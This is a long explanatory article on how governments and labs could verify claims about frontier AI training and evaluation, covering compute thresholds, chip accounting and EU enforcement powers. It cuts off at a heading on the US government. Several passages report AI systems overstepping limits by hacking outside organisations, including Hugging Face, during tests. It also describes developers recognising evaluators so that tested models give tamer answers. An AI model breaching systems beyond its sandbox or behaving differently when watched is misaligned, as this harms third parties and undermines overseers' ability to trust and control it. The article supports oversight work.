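# Verifying frontier AI development: who can check what AI labs are training and testing, and where national borders stop them

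## What verification means in frontier AI development

Verifying frontier AI development means establishing whether a claim about how someone builds or uses frontier models is true, using evidence that the party making the claim cannot easily fake. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The claim may come from a lab, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains these models, or from a state. A typical claim is that no training above a certain size has taken place, or that a model went through a particular safety test before customers got it.

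AI verification takes much of its vocabulary from nuclear arms control, a much older practice. Governments have begun to check the AI labs on their own territory, but as of December 2026, no international agreement limits frontier training, so verification between states exists only as proposals and experiments.

### How a frontier model comes about

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which produce nonsense before training. In pretraining, a lab runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step until the model is good at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, running for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of chips in the leading projects of early 2025 closer to hundreds of thousands.

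Later training turns the raw model into one that follows instructions or operates a computer. The lab fine-tunes it on chosen examples and has it practise tasks with rewards for good results. The lab's staff can then use the model before anyone outside has heard of it. The lab also runs evaluations, which test the model's abilities and behaviour. Release is the last step, though the lab may choose not to release the model.

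Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions from it. The balance between training and inference changes. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that "reasoning" models do much more of their calculation while answering, so inference may matter more than it did when the first rules on training were under discussion.

Outsiders mainly see the start and end of this process. Satellites can spot a data centre big enough for pretraining by its cooling plant and large power supply, and outsiders can try the product once it is released. In between, most details are "invisible by default", as Harack and colleagues put it. Satellite images show roughly how big a building is, and other sources may give a rough idea of the chips inside, but neither shows whether those chips are training a new model or serving an old one to customers.

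Baker and colleagues give several reasons why testing the public product does not make up for this. Such tests miss anything a developer runs privately, such as a cyberattack operation or unsafe research. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them tamer answers. Testers also cannot tell a model's history from its behaviour alone. If a model is easy to misuse, its safeguards may have been weak from the start, or someone may have trained them away.

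### Two meanings of "test"

People use "frontier model test" to mean either a training run, the computation that creates a new model or substantially improves an old one, or an evaluation of an existing model. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are right to treat these as separate problems in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because cheating takes different forms in each.

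To verify a training run, the verifier checks whether a set of chips together did more computation than the rules allow. A lab that cheats would hide some of that computation. To verify an evaluation, the verifier has to be sure that the model being tested is the one the lab actually uses, and both sides have to be sure that their secrets are protected. The evaluation also has to measure what it is meant to measure. Scher and Thiergart think this last difficulty could remain even if the others were solved, because the science of evaluation is still young.

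States have reasons to care about both training runs and evaluation results. News of a rival's training run gives early warning of a capability that does not exist yet, and Harack and colleagues take seriously the old worry that a state expecting to fall behind may attack first. Once a model exists, evaluation results give a better idea of what it can do. For example, before millions of people have access to a model, a government might want to know how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

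Verification should also cover models that never leave the lab. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, reports that in the summer of 2026 systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside companies while undergoing tests, and that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A rule that takes effect only at release would not have applied to any of this. Taylor set up the US government's testing centre for AI and now runs an AI company, so has an interest in the subject, but the events support the point regardless. Taylor compares today's evaluations to checking a silicon wafer at the end of the production line, which shows that it failed but not which step went wrong.

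### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

In arms control, "verification" has long had a fairly settled meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes it as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes verification from monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring is the gathering of data. Verification is the judgement about whether the data show compliance, which Ifft places at the political level. Enforcement follows, through incentives and sanctions.

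Filming the server racks in a data centre is monitoring. Concluding from the footage and the power records that the site did only its declared work is verification. Cutting off the site's electricity would be enforcement.

The separation has practical uses. Under the major US-Soviet treaties, Ifft explains, inspectors could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", which made their visits less confrontational and left the decision to people who could also draw on intelligence. It also means that a sound finding may not lead to action. In 2003 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the United Nations. When Ifft wrote, neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly had acted on the report.

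Most proposals for AI also separate detecting violations from responding to them. The chip-tracking methods in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, detect violations and leave the response to others. Some hardware would do both, such as a chip that checks whether work is approved and blocks it if not. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such use, because whoever controls the blocking has a good deal of power.

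### Missed breaches and false alarms

Any verification scheme can miss a breach or raise a false alarm. The IAEA treats these as the two types of error in a statistical test. Every measurement has some noise, so inspectors set a threshold and investigate any result beyond it. If they raise the threshold, they get fewer false alarms but miss more breaches. Only better measurements, or more of them, reduce both errors together.

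The agency generally sets the chance of a false alarm at around 1%. Its common targets for catching a breach are much looser: 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on how hard inspectors need to look. The targets determine how many items they must check, by the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the site, D is the smallest number a cheat would have to falsify, and β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept. The result is rounded up.

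Suppose a data centre has 1,000 server racks, and a forbidden training run would need at least 20 of them. Inspectors would have to examine 109 racks to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20, assuming they can recognise a misused rack. For a 50% chance, they would need to examine only 35. But if the forbidden run needed only two racks, they would have to examine 684 for a 90% chance. Smaller violations take more inspection to find, which is much of the reason proposals for verifying AI development concentrate on very large training runs.

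False alarms also do damage. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites, and governments that felt obliged to make statements before anyone had properly analysed the data. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an unclear signal in steps, starting with a request for clarification and, if necessary, going as far as temporarily pausing the chips in question.

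Whatever threshold is chosen, a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it has no secret project is far harder, because inspectors may have gone to the wrong site or interviewed the wrong people. Harack and colleagues suggest one way to reduce this difficulty, which is to track an input that every such project needs and that exists in a known, finite amount. The more of that input the verifier can account for, the less remains for a secret project.

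### Why compute is the usual handle

For AI, the input to verify is compute, meaning the amount of calculation and, in practice, the chips that supply it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists five properties that make compute useful for verification. It is necessary for training frontier models, and the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable because the chips sit in large buildings. It is excludable, meaning that one party can keep it from another, unlike code, which anyone with a copy can use. It is also quantifiable. Finally, its supply is concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

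The supply chain is also concentrated beyond TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The paper cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which is a large number, but the chips are mass-produced and have owners.

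The other ingredients are much harder to use for verification. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. People carry ideas in their heads, and Harack and colleagues think monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible. Electricity can be measured but has too many other uses, so Baker and colleagues would count chips and use power readings as supporting evidence.

Besides compute, the UN Scientific Advisory Board would have verifiers check the origin of training data, the location of AI systems and whether developers follow their declared safety procedures. The methods it lists are human audits, tamper-resistant software records, hardware and protection for whistleblowers. Its most concrete idea is a reporting system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notice before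 granting access. The Board considers this technically feasible. It does not expect verifiers to infer a model's intentions from its weights, because current techniques for understanding a model's internals are too weak.

The experts the Board drew on disagreed widely about whether chips could be made to prove to a rival state what they had computed. Optimists estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible.

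Verification that relies on chips may also become less effective over time. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, the developer can hide the work in more places. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does. Baker and colleagues accept that no scheme can hold back a given capability forever, but they think verification at the frontier gives people time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

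### Why missiles were easier

The early nuclear treaties had no on-site inspectors. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces how the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and then the missile agreements of 1972, relied wholly on national technical means, such as satellites, with which one state can observe another without its consent. On-site inspection of missiles began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Missiles are fairly simple to inspect because they have a physical location and a recognisable shape, and cutting one up destroys it permanently.

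A model is a file, so its owner can delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The inspectors could not tell from the deletion that a copy exists.

The chips are physical objects that can be located, but their location does not show what they are computing. The same processor can run a permitted medical model and then a forbidden training run, and as Harack and colleagues point out, a finished computation does not show which hardware performed it. A developer might also split one large run into many small jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues therefore conclude that satellites and spies, which once verified rules on missiles by themselves, cannot do the same for rules on AI development, and that the inspected state has to cooperate.

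Cooperating with inspectors puts a lab's secrets at risk, because an inspector who sees enough code and data to check a training run also sees what a competitor would most like to steal. States never gave the Biological Weapons Convention a formal verification system, partly for a similar reason: effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology.

Missiles are a demanding standard, however. Harack and colleagues also compare AI with cyberweapons, which someone can build in any country on ordinary hardware costing a few hundred dollars. Frontier AI development costs at least tens of millions of dollars and fills large buildings, so verifying it looks quite tractable by comparison.

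### Who checks whom

Verification is easiest, at least in principle, when a state checks its own labs, because it can pass a law and send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart concede that domestic checks might be enough for a while if one country, the United States in their example, kept a secure lead through chip export controls and tight security around its models.

At the international level, states have to check each other, and the inspected party may have an intelligence service helping it cheat. Domestic and international verification depend on each other. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that governments may refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see rivals doing the same, and the United States and China have no agreement that would let them see this. A government that signed one would have to answer for its labs, and if a lab broke the rules, the other side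 would need to work out whether the government had been complicit.

Labs could in principle also check each other. They have a reason to, because each worries that caution will make it fall behind a less careful competitor, but this is the least developed of the three arrangements. The closest proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggests a standards body that the leading labs would fund. It would test models that the labs volunteer up to thirty days before release. Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions that need to be measured.

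## Turning a rule into a claim that can be checked

Inspectors need a claim that evidence could show to be false. "We are not developing dangerous AI" is hard to check because there is no agreed measure of danger, the promise covers every building in the country, and a lab often learns what a model can do only after training it. A much narrower promise is "No training run above 10^26 FLOP took place at these twelve data centres between January and June." (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.) This promise specifies a quantity, a limit, a list of places and a period, so inspectors with enough access might be able to settle it.

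It also leaves out most of what people worry about. Ideally, Scher and Thiergart would have states approve advanced AI projects based on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. They settle for a limit on training compute because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge such arguments. The *Summary* of their work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect" proxy for capabilities.

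A lab can also keep to the wording of a claim and still defeat its purpose. How easily it can do so depends on whether the claim is about training compute, chips, evaluations, safety practices or the pace of improvement.

### Training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. For each token, a forward pass through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as much, and this brings the total to 6.

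Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built R1 on a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate of about 4 × 10^24 that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Counting all 671 billion parameters would make the answer eighteen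 times too high, and R1 would appear to be over the EU threshold.

To check a claim about training compute, a verifier would want two estimates, one based on the parameter and token counts in the lab's records and the other on the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. If the lab had understated its token count, the second estimate would be higher than the first, and the lab would have to explain what else the chips were used for.

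Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, roughly 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, and training at 8-bit precision can roughly double the speed, so the real number may be lower.

This was a very large cluster in 2023, but it is much less remarkable now. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the TPU chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents. The 29,000 chips are about 1.5% of that. If one lab could use the whole shipment for a single run, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a day and a half.

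The definition of a "training run" matters as much as the threshold. A developer can split a run into small jobs and rent the chips from several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a job above the threshold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring and argues that newer training methods make it much more feasible, because the separate groups of chips need to exchange results less often. When developers trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If the rule counts each job separately, the developer has not broken it. Nor has a lab that stops just below the threshold, saves the weights and starts a "new" run from them the next day. Drafters can close both gaps by counting all the computation that goes into a model, wherever and whenever it happens, but the verifier then has to follow the model's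 whole history.

### The thresholds and the reasons for them

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Effect of crossing it | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties | 2,900 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked | Duty to report safety test results | 29,000 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Transparency and safety duties for the developer | 29,000 |
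| MIRI's draft treaty, upper limit | 10^24 | Proposed | Ban | 290 |
| MIRI's draft treaty, lower limit | 10^22 | Proposed | Approval and monitoring | 3 |

The chip counts assume the same speed as before. The legal powers behind the thresholds differ a good deal, but so do the purposes.

The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and places additional obligations on its provider, as *Beyond Training* (2026) explains. It is acceptable for a threshold that leads to closer scrutiny to catch some harmless models. When legislators agreed on the threshold in 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models that outsiders believed to be above it.

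California uses the same figure, 10^26, as President Biden's executive order. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that the order required developers to report the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to get harmful behaviour out of a model. A threshold this high is attractive because it exempts nearly every developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden on the industry stays low because only a few companies can train at this scale, and only once or twice a year. That was a fair description in 2025, but it becomes less accurate each quarter as more chips ship.

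MIRI's draft treaty aims instead to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because, they reason, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, respectively. The lower limit is meant to let inspectors see medium-sized runs and check that they use only approved methods.

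### The number and use of chips

A data centre might claim that it holds 100,000 AI chips and used them only to serve customers. A verifier can check the first part by counting the chips. For the second part, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks entries in it. The data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

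The lower the threshold, the more complete the register has to be, so a strict limit is much harder to verify than a loose one, even with identical equipment. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 10 million chip-days over 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 29% of them, so a verifier who has reliably accounted for more than 71% can rule out such a run. For 10^25 FLOP the verifier would need to account for about 97%, and for the draft treaty's 10^24, about 99.7%. If the country has ten such sites, the verifier has to add up the unexplained chip-days across all of them, because a cheat could split the run between sites.

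A lab's claim that a site runs "inference only" could be true even if the lab uses the site to build its next model. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. One site could generate millions of attempts while another, perhaps in a different country, updates the weights, which takes much less computation. The rule's drafters would have to restrict how the outputs are used, and inspectors could not check that from chip activity alone.

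They also need a cut-off below which nobody counts chips. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues allows up to 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored facilities, about $500,000 worth in 2025. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, so the cut-off seems to protect the ban fairly well. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days, so someone could carry out such a run on unmonitored chips.

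### Evaluations and safety practices

The claim "Before release, the lab tested this model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the model scored below the limit" is about a particular file on a particular date. The evidence would be the test records, an independent repeat of the test, and a cryptographic fingerprint that shows whether the tested and released weights are the same. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that could run only code both sides have approved. They doubt that today's chips would withstand an attempted break-in by a well-resourced state.

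Even when a lab tests the right model, it can skew the result by choosing easy questions, withholding tools such as a web browser, or giving the model little time to think. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that longer reasoning, or picking the best of many answers, can greatly change a model's risks without any further training. A useful claim would therefore specify the tools and the amount of inference as well as the score. Testing just before release also comes too late to catch risks from internal use. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use.

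All this establishes only what the test result was. Because the science of evaluation is young, even a genuine low score may be weak evidence that the danger is low.

Claims about safety practices are broader still. "We followed our safety framework" can be checked only once someone breaks it into specific events, such as whether staff finished a risk assessment before the run began, whether a named executive approved it, and whether a particular safeguard was switched on. Records, interviews and whistleblowers can all provide evidence of these events. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblowers to be effective for a wide range of claims.

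But the lab usually wrote the framework, so it can promise little, amend the text before an inconvenient deadline, or produce an assessment that meets every formal requirement without examining anything. *Beyond Training* relays a similar criticism of the EU Act, that it leaves private companies to define critical risks. An inspector can establish that a document exists and predates the training run, but judging its quality is a matter of expert opinion, and a rival state's expert may well disagree.

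### The pace of improvement

In autumn 2026 the labs themselves began to propose limits on how fast models improve. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggests comparing developers by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

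*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal under which each lab would commit not to pass a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger clusters, but it is hard to check. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its 13 models on text from its own codebase. Rival labs would need a common text that none of them had trained on, and the verifier would need access to the raw pretrained model, which customers never use.

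A lab could also respect the limit and keep improving its models, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and so does not count. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also relays Anthropic's worry that labs would spend a pause finding better ways to train, then presumably jump ahead when it ended.

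*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI among its proposed principles for legislation. Anthropic itself promises to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before applying it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Parekh notes that the proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly inadequate and wants development to stop altogether.

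The promise does little for safety, but it is fairly easy to check because it has a start date, an end date and a forbidden use. Logs of who ran the model, and for what, would provide much of the evidence. However, the wording leaves gaps. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, safety research is exempt although its results may also make models more capable, and the restriction begins only when training ends, so staff could use a nearly finished version before then. Someone inside the lab would therefore have to look at the actual projects. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats outside evaluators with employee-like access as the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

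### How well compute stands in for danger

The claim about training compute is the easiest of these to state as a number and to check from outside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers can estimate compute before a model exists. But the report considers compute a limited predictor of risk, partly because compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and advises against using it alone. Some researchers defend compute thresholds if governments implement them well, some would combine them with other measures, and some would avoid them.

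According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a threshold works only if training an advanced model takes a large, monitored cluster and any model that developers can train below the threshold is harmless. Splitting runs across small clusters undermines the monitoring, and several other trends make models below the threshold more dangerous.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. People sometimes cite such figures as an argument against compute thresholds, but the figures measure the cost of running models, while the thresholds apply to training. They also measure the price of a given test score, which can fall faster than the price of useful work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price buyers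 pay per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens.

The relevant figure for training is smaller. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which is still fast enough to make a fixed threshold obsolete. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four, and the 29,000 chips needed would fall to 2,900 and then to 290. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2.

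The estimate may already be out of date. Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluator METR, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of this. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks more efficient use of compute is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and therefore prefers loss to compute as a pacing measure.

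Reinforcement learning weakens any threshold that counts only pretraining. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pretraining compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference now matter more. The obvious remedy is to count all training, as the EU and California do. The total is then harder to calculate, since generating attempts takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and only the updates take 6, but a lab has the records it needs. Counting all training does not help much with small modifications to an existing model, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

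Heavy inference is harder to deal with because it happens after training is over. Without changing the weights, a lab can use more computation on each answer or run thousands of copies together. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the existing training thresholds imposes any obligation on inference. Inference capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

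The last problem is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. A large "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the answers, sometimes including the reasoning. Worked examples this good are rare in ordinary web text, so the student can approach the teacher's abilities with far less training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distillation could keep capable models below the thresholds.

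Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters is trained on 5 trillion tokens of a teacher model's output. The training would take 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the threshold of even MIRI's ban. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters, generating those tokens takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times as much, but this may not count towards any threshold because it is inference. A recital in the EU AI Act does include synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, which works when a lab uses its own teacher. If the lab collects the answers through a competitor's public product, the computation happens on the competitor's chips, and neither company's records necessarily show what the answers were for.

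### Lower thresholds and capability triggers

One reply is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold by delegated act, without full approval by Parliament. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 4 × 10^24 after three years.

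Each time governments lower a compute threshold, the rule covers more people who are doing nothing alarming. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several harmful uses of small models with the compute needed for ordinary work such as transcribing calls, filtering spam and predicting protein structures. It found that simply lowering limits far enough to block the attacks would significantly disrupt legitimate business and research. Frontier models are some way above that level of compute, so governments can lower today's thresholds for a few years, but not indefinitely.

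Scher and colleagues go further and would restrict the research that makes training more efficient. They propose this with regret, arguing that home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The restriction would slow the erosion of the threshold, but it replaces a claim about chips with one about what thousands of researchers are working on, which is much harder to verify. To deal with inference, they would set the training limit low enough that no model capable of catastrophic harm ever exists, since controlling the use of such a model would take more invasive measures.

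Another reply is to add capability triggers, which impose obligations based on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. Amodei's proposed legislation includes such thresholds. According to Parekh's summary, they would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not improved to match their capabilities. A distilled model that helps people build weapons would meet such a threshold even if it was trained with only 9 × 10^23 FLOP. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk of an advanced system, including failures nobody has foreseen. Evaluations also require a model to test, so most of the training has happened before they can begin.

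Compute thresholds and evaluations work better in sequence. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, so a compute threshold can determine who must notify the authorities and accept scrutiny. Evaluations during and after training can then determine what the developer may do with the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly describes thresholds as a way to prompt audits before training begins. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is worse, because nobody would think to evaluate it. That is a reason to set the compute threshold lower than one would for a ban.

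## Which government bodies can check AI labs, and with what powers

A compute threshold achieves little unless an official body receives the developer's notice and can check it. By December 2026, the European Commission, the US government, three US states, Britain and China had some arrangement for looking at frontier models. Most of these arrangements depend heavily on what the lab chooses to show.

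Five criteria are useful for comparing these bodies. The body needs a legal right of access, because a lab with something to hide will not volunteer it. Its staff need enough technical skill to understand what they see. It should be independent of the labs and of politicians who want a particular answer. It has to keep secrets, since it may handle weights and source code that rivals would pay a great deal for. It also needs jurisdiction over the lab, which may have its headquarters in one country, its chips in another and customers around the world.

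Some bodies can learn of a training run while it is under way, but others hear about a product only once it is on their market, which would have been too late for the hacking incidents of summer 2026.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Labs plan their compute well in advance, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. But the duty applies to companies that put models on the EU market, so a lab training a model purely for its own use could argue that it isn't covered.

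Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how its powers escalate. The Commission can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model.

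Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million is therefore the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, along with the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for a lab to recognise evaluators and give them more cautious answers.

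In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It must have evidence that, at first sight, points to an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

Under the same regulation, the Commission must check an outside expert's independence before appointing them. It has to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a lab, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security, and the lab can object to a particular expert. These rules are sensible, but they shrink an already small pool of candidates, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for a lab recently.

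The Commission's weakest point is its lack of skilled staff, without whom a right to inspect model weights is of little use. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit responsible for the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". He contrasted the unit with the team that enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms, which was bigger and had years of experience in competition cases. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

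The Commission began to use its powers in October. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked the providers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. According to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. This is fairly good evidence that a legal right of access is valuable, since the labs' partial cooperation did not give the regulator what it needed.

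The Commission's requests to these two labs concern break-ins that summer, when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected anyone based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. According to The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

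### The dispute over the research exemption

Both sets of break-ins happened while the labs were testing models, and the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The answer will largely determine whether the EU can check labs' research and testing or only the models they put on the market.

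The labs have a reasonable case because developers need somewhere to test dangerous abilities, and the exclusion exists so that research does not need a regulator's approval. If the Commission can treat a failed test as an infringement, labs may run fewer tests or disclose fewer failures. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act gives the Commission this power.

But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The tests reached Hugging Face's servers, which are real-world systems, although the labs can answer that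 nobody intended this.

The Commission's reading looks stronger for a lab that already sells frontier models in the EU, because the lab's duty to assess risks is already in force, but weaker for a model that the lab never intends to release. If the EU's courts accept the labs' reading, the Commission would still receive notice that a training run had passed 10^25 FLOP, but it could do little about the model until the model reached the market.

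### The US federal government

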